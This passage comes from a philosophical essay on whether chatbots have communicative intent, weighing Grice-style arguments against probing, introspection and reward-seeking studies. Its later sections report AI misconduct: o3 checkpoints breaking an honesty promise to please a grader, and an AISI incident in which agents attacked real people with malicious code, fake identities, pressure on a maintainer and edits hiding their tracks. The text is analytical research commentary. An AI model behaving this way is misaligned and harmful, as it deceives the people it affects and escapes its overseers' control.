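Shanahan doesn't rule out intent in principle. He distinguishes the model from the system around it, and says that whether a robot partly controlled by a language model has communicative intent depends on exactly how the model and robot are connected. He was writing in 2022 about robots with a few simple actions, so his verdict on BOT doesn't automatically apply to today's agents.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, has a different doubt about feedback. He finds it odd that a "relatively marginal" stage of training should determine whether a system's internal states are about the world, when pretraining accounts for most of what impresses us. But the amount of training in a stage is a poor guide to whether it makes that difference. A thermostat controls nothing until someone connects it to the boiler, even though connecting it is a small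 part of making a heating system.

### Reward and intention

The most detailed argument that feedback falls short comes from Stone and Stojnić. It has three steps.

1. An intention to communicate is an intention to get some particular proposition across, whereas a reward model scores strings of text. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that she thinks it is P. A chatbot trained to please might answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. The "yes" is there because raters like agreement, whatever it means in context.
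2. Many philosophers hold that forming an intention commits you to something and closes off alternatives. Someone who has decided to take the train stops comparing flights. A system that picks whatever promises the most reward need not commit itself to anything.
3. Grice's conditions require the speaker to aim at changing the listener's mind by way of the listener's recognition of that aim. A reward model tracks the average preferences of paid raters, not the state of mind of the person now reading. Stone and Stojnić wonder what Grice's requirement would even amount to for such a system.

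They say the argument also applies to agents and to models that reason step by step, because the extra machinery only adds constraints on a choice that the same reward model still guides.

This argument works well against anyone who infers intent directly from RLHF, but as an argument that intent is absent, it relies too heavily on the reward. Developers use the reward model during training, and the finished chatbot ordinarily answers users without it. The trained system may now aim at something other than what training rewarded. Humans intend to express propositions, even though natural selection did not involve scoring our ancestors on the propositions they expressed. The point about commitment also looks weaker for an agent that writes a plan and then follows it for hours, though experiments would have to establish whether the plan controls what the agent does. Stone and Stojnić's strongest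 point concerns Grice's third condition, which nothing in the training obviously encourages, although Bender and Koller never required that condition.

### Answerability

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no improvement in the models could make a difference. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others may challenge and you may have to defend or withdraw. Speakers keep score of one another's commitments, but Fenoglio says that when a person talks to a language model, only the person keeps score. Only people decide whether an output is correct and bear the consequences of relying on it, and an output that no human takes up has no standing. He argues that a more capable model makes these facts easier to forget but doesn't change them.

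Bender's lecture relies on a similar idea. If someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks you if it's raining, and you say yes, you are on record as having said something relevant to the umbrella, even if you later deny it. Bender asks who is on record when a machine produces the text. Sometimes several parties are, as when she searched for an urgent-care nurse line for a relative and Google highlighted a phone number that was really for questions about benefits. The organisation behind the page was committed to the full text of its page, and Google was committed to the number being an answer to her search. She also mentions that Air Canada had to honour a bereavement-fare policy its chatbot had produced.

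The Air Canada case fits Fenoglio's account, because the company was held responsible, not the chatbot. But the case doesn't show whether the chatbot was trying to inform the customer. The two-year-old who wants a cookie has a purpose in speaking, though she isn't answerable for what she says either. Fenoglio says that his test concerns a system's position in a social practice and that no behaviour could satisfy it. Failing the test is therefore no evidence about a system's purposes. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

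Leighton distinguishes more clearly between responding to norms and owning them. A system that corrects itself when challenged, for instance, is responding to norms, but to own them it would have to treat its claims as commitments it can be held to. He thinks language models respond to norms without owning them.

### Meaning without intent

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that chatbots' sentences have no literal meaning. They claim that words have literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none.

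In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else assumes she means a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, and they conclude that her intention settled which meaning "bat" had. They extend the point to all words. Any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and they think a speaker's attitudes, which may be wholly implicit, are needed to connect it to the conventions of one of them.

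On their account, readers give a chatbot's output an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and the reply mentions bats, you take the word to mean the animals, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant and obviously false. You can learn something true this way, even though the words meant nothing. This is the most thorough version of the view that readers supply the meaning.

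Part of their case against the models depends on a technical mistake. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (list of numbers) whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment, but that is true only at the first step. As Grindrod explains, a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then recalculates each word's vector from the words around it, so "bank" gets a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. They also describe fine-tuning as more token prediction, which is wrong for reinforcement learning.

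The step from ambiguity to meaninglessness is doubtful even without these mistakes. If nobody's intention settles which kind of bat is in the window, the sentence still has two possible meanings. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is hardly ambiguous. Grindrod borrows a reply to the point about infinitely many possible languages from the philosopher Emma Borg. Setting up the conventions of English may have required people's intentions, but it doesn't follow that every use of a convention requires such an intention.

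Grindrod offers two accounts of how a model could use words meaningfully without communicative intent. The first draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who deal with the thing named and add information about it, from its consumers, who pick up the name and the information from others. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod suggests that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. Evans himself required speakers to intend to join the practice, but Grindrod drops this condition. The second account draws on Ruth Millikan, who holds that words have meaning because of the functions that have kept people reproducing them. A language model produces a word because of how people have used it, so its output is part of the word's history, unlike a sentence that an ant happens to trace in the sand.

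Stone and Stojnić argue that even in people, intention doesn't determine which word a speaker has used. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" by mistake, but they have still used the word "bat", with its usual meaning. This depends on which item they retrieved from their mental vocabulary and whether it traces back through other speakers to the word's origin. Stone and Stojnić think something similar can hold for a language model. The tennis case is compatible with the Sita case, although Hattiangadi and Schoubye draw a conflicting lesson from the latter. An intention may determine which of a word's established meanings applies without being what gives the word a meaning.

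Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, accuses Bender and her co-authors of inferring from a lack of intent that the text itself has no meaning. He points out that he could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" with some feeling for its grammar but no idea what it means. Nobody could then report that he said the dog barks, because he would have to know what his words meant. But he would have used real Swahili words, and the sentence would still mean that the dog barks. Dust that settled into the same shape would contain no words. Green argues that language models, like him in this example, produce real words because their output is sensitive to grammar.

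Critics of chatbots have a practical reason to accept that the outputs mean something. Stone and Stojnić describe how the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose among her essays. It told her that it was reading "every word" and praised lines she had never written. A critic who calls those statements false has to grant that the words meant something. Bender does the same when she says in her lecture that New York's chatbot gave out false information. In her slides, she also treats standing meaning as something people get from a text through their knowledge of the language, before they ask what anyone meant by it. So she can deny that chatbots have intent without holding that their outputs are meaningless.

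## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

Reading a chatbot's answers is not enough to settle whether it means them, because a system that meant nothing could produce the same sentences. Researchers have instead examined models' internal states, altered those states to see how the output changes, and recorded what agents do over many steps.

### Recognising what a user wants

Bender and Koller held that form alone gives a learner too little to connect expressions with the intents of the people who use them. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, ran a test that comes close to checking this. In each message, someone shows the model something they have made. The ending stays the same, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The opening sentence indicates whether the sender wants recognition or criticism, for example by showing that they are proud of the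 birdhouse or want to hear about its flaws.

Kwon recorded each model's internal state just before it replied and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from this state which response the sender wanted. The openings came in eight wordings, and Kwon always tested the probe on a wording left out of its training. It scored 100% on six models from four families. A classifier given only the words of the message scored 48%, about the same as guessing. In a harder version, the sender only hints at what they want, by mentioning that the object is a birthday present for their mother or that it is going in a portfolio. The probe still scored between 87% and 95%, although the words-only classifier rose to 65%.

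Kwon also tested two of the models after pretraining, before their developers trained them to follow instructions. The probe scored 99% on both. This counts against the 2020 argument, because predicting text had taught these models to tell two intents apart. Defenders can point out that the octopus also learned which messages call for praise without knowing what a coconut was, and a model might do the same without knowing what a birdhouse is. If so, form still carries much more information about what people want than Bender and Koller allowed.

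The result doesn't support critics who credit feedback for the ability either, since the ability was there before the feedback. It fits better with Andreas's view that predicting text leads models to represent the intentions of its writers.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* reports a related test in which several models were given the rules of invented languages, without examples, and each produced 50 outputs per rule. The rules went against the usual patterns of written text, so copying familiar patterns would often have produced wrong outputs. The outputs still shifted in the direction the rules required, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Outputs from the one model without instruction training shifted less. The models were evidently using the content of the instructions. Following an instruction requires recognising what somebody else wants, but a model can do that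 without wanting to tell them anything.

Recognising what a sender wanted didn't always affect the reply. Three of Kwon's six models respected a wish for recognition only 57% to 65% of the time, and otherwise offered feedback nobody had asked for. The other three respected it 82% to 93% of the time. Kwon then pushed the internal states of the three lower-scoring models towards "wants recognition". This raised their scores to between 85% and 98%, but in two of them it also removed most of the criticism that other senders had explicitly requested.

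A model can contain information about an intent and make little use of it, so a successful probe is weak evidence that anything inside the model works as a purpose. It would be better evidence if changing something suspected of being a purpose changed the text to match.

### Planning a rhyme and disowning a word

In 2025, researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it wrote rhyming couplets. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also inserted a planned word of their own in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with it 70% of the time. They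 found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, possibly because their tools missed some.

This result shows that a system which produces one word at a time can still plan further ahead. The plan shaped the middle of the line as well as the end. But it was a plan about form, because "rabbit" was a candidate only for its rhyme with "grab it". The poems offer no evidence of a plan about what a reader will believe or do. They do make the 2021 paper's claim about ability harder to accept without an argument, which the paper doesn't give, because planning is part of what that ability would require.

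In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can tell what they intended to say from what they didn't. He showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and then put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

A model could reach this verdict from the text of the conversation alone, because "bread" was an odd reply. To rule this out, Lindsey inserted a representation of bread into the model's internal state at the point where it had processed the original sentence. The text didn't change, but the model was now more likely to accept the word as its own, and it gave an invented reason for having chosen it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, inserting an unrelated concept, or the right concept after the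 answer, didn't have the same effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested.

These models seem to consult a trace of what they were about to say, much as a person who says "bat" for "racket" knows it was a slip. However, the trace may be only a prediction of the next word. Lindsey puts "intentions" in quotation marks when describing it and warns that the mechanism could be shallow. Intending to say a word also falls well short of intending to communicate a message. In a word-association game, you can know you meant to say "bread" without trying to tell anyone anything about bread.

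Chatbots can invent reasons for what they say, so asking them what they meant is unreliable. The researchers who studied the couplets also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It said it had carried the one, but internally it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

In another experiment, Lindsey told models that he might insert a "thought" into their processing and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the inserted concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, and almost never reported one when he had inserted nothing. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large open models. These models could often detect that something unusual had happened but couldn't identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete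 words. A general sense that something is unusual can't fully explain the "bread" result, because only the matching concept made the difference there.

Training after pretraining appears to matter here. None of the pretrained models Lindsey tested did better than chance at noticing inserted concepts, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traces the ability to later training. This gives the critics some support. But later training includes much besides feedback, such as imitating example answers, and a model that has never learned to answer questions may fail simply because the test is a question. Neither result covers the test with the planted word.

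### Aiming at the grader

Stone and Stojnić argued that reinforcement learning produces a system that chooses whatever promises the most reward, but a finished model might aim at something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) tested what models aim at by changing their beliefs about the grader, the program or model that scores their answers.

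Researchers took saved copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another version on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave each version a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.

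| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later copy was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, and it stopped only when it learned that the grader preferred honesty, so the documents didn't corrupt a previously honest model. Højmark and colleagues also used trivial preferences in coding tasks, such as which kind of quotation marks a program should contain. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so it hadn't simply become more eager to please everyone.

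They found a similar effect in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something like an aim, and that the aim can determine whether a model keeps its word. The model changed its behavior based on what it believed would earn approval, as one would expect of a system that wants approval. The result also supports Stone and Stojnić where their argument was weak, because reward influenced these models through their beliefs as well as their training history. However, the copies weren't the o3 that the public used, and the size of the effect varied by task.

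Trying to please a grader can go along with an intent to communicate with the user, but it doesn't have to. A call-centre worker who knows her supervisor is listening may ask "Is there anything else I can help you with?" purely to get a good score, but she is still asking the caller. A programmer who uses double quotation marks because the marking software rewards them isn't telling anyone anything. Most of the o3 tasks are closer to the programmer's case, so they show that an aim shapes the text, but not that the model intends to communicate with the reader.

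The result fits well with Bender's suggestion that the intent of such machines, if they have any, is engagement without commitment to content. The model's promise held only while the grader seemed to favour honesty, so there was not much commitment behind it. Critics would be helped more by evidence that a model trained to satisfy users tries to change what they believe and adjusts when it fails. Finding such evidence would require studying how models interact with people.

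### The fake accounts

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

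In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

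The case is stronger than GPT-4's excuse to the TaskRabbit worker because the conduct lasted much longer and included a response to a setback. How well does it meet Grice's three conditions?

He first requires that the speaker intend to produce some belief in the listener. The agent's conduct is hard to describe without attributing such an intention to it. The fake identities were useful only if the maintainer came to believe that other people wanted the code accepted, and editing the record makes sense as an attempt to remove a suspicion.

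The speaker must also intend the listener to recognise that intention. The agent hid a lot, including the code's purpose and the fact that the accounts had a single author. But it couldn't hide the immediate aim of a comment urging approval, because the maintainer had to see that the commenter wanted the code approved. An ordinary liar likewise hides that a statement is false but lets the listener see that they are meant to believe it.

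Finally, Grice's third condition is that the speaker must intend this recognition to be part of the listener's reason for believing. An endorsement is more like Grice's drawing than his photograph, because it carries weight only if the maintainer thinks somebody is vouching for the code. The tactic therefore works in the way the third condition describes, but that doesn't show that the agent intended it to. The agent might only have learned from online discussions that code with several supporters tends to get accepted. Of the three conditions, this is the one the agent least clearly meets, and the one Stone and Stojnić pressed hardest. Bender and Koller's looser definition requires only a purpose pursued by speaking, and under that definition there is a good case that the agent has an intent.

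AISI also describes messages that no human was meant to act on. One agent posted a public offer to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, and included instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. On Fenoglio's account, an output that no human takes up has no standing, yet these messages worked. They also pose a problem for the view that human readers supply all the meaning, although machines have exchanged useful signals for decades without anyone attributing intent to them.

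### Why goals and beliefs are hard to attribute

Any verdict on the fake accounts depends on what the agent believed and wanted. Three Google DeepMind researchers, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), explain why this is hard to establish in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. We usually infer one of three things (a belief, a desire or an action) from the other two. If a dog wants food and walks to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. We can be fairly sure what animals want, but we often know neither the goals nor the beliefs of a language model, so many combinations of the two could explain the same action.

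A model's beliefs also change easily with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it maintained this so persistently that they thought its belief about its identity had changed and it wasn't lying. In ordinary conversation, a model only produces text, so if it contradicts itself, no other behavior shows which statement it believed.

This last problem is easier with agents, because their actions can contradict their statements. The agent's goal in the AISI case is also fairly clear, since it was trying to finish the task it had been set. Its beliefs are less clear, particularly whether it thought the maintainer was real. If it thought the situation was a simulation, it might have been playing a part and may not have intended to mislead an actual person.

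Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) investigated this by recreating the scenario in simulation. They report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

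This makes role-play a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule it out. A model's answer when questioned may differ from whatever guided its action, as the explanation of 36 plus 59 shows. The agent may also have had no settled belief on the matter. People can deceive themselves in this way too, and we don't usually conclude that they had no intent.

Smith and colleagues suggest a way to study the related question of whether deception is a learned reflex or depends on what the deceiver thinks its target believes. A dog that doesn't need the toilet may whine at the door to get into the garden. If it keeps whining in exactly the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. The AISI agent changed its behaviour when challenged, which is evidence against a simple reflex. A proper test would vary what the maintainer knows and suspects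 over many runs, and check whether the agent's messages change accordingly.

### What this means for risk

A company can decide whether to give an agent an email account without first settling whether the agent means what it says. If the agent talks a maintainer into accepting malicious code, the code does the same damage either way. Smith and colleagues make the same point about deception that is only a reflex, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat conduct like Mythos 5's as important evidence even if the model had reasoned that nothing was real.

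Intent still matters in choosing a remedy. Developers can measure a habit of flattery and train it away, but a model that aims at its grader's approval may behave well in the tests meant to catch it and differently when nothing indicates that it is being graded. Højmark and colleagues warn that ordinary safety training may fail to remove such an aim, because during training the model can look the same as one that shares its developers' goals.

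Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, worry that people who think of these systems as parrots may underestimate them, and so become more vulnerable to the risks and less inclined to demand regulation. This is a reasonable worry about how people hear the phrase, though they offer no evidence that it has had this effect. It is less fair as a criticism of the 2021 paper, which argued that text from language models is dangerous partly because readers wrongly assume someone is behind it.

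The maintainer was in that position, facing several apparent people who could never be held to anything they wrote. Bender's concern is who is accountable for such words, and a finding that the agent had intended them wouldn't have given the maintainer anyone to complain to. In this case, AISI took responsibility. It had chosen to leave the agent's internet access on, and it contacted the people affected and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind.
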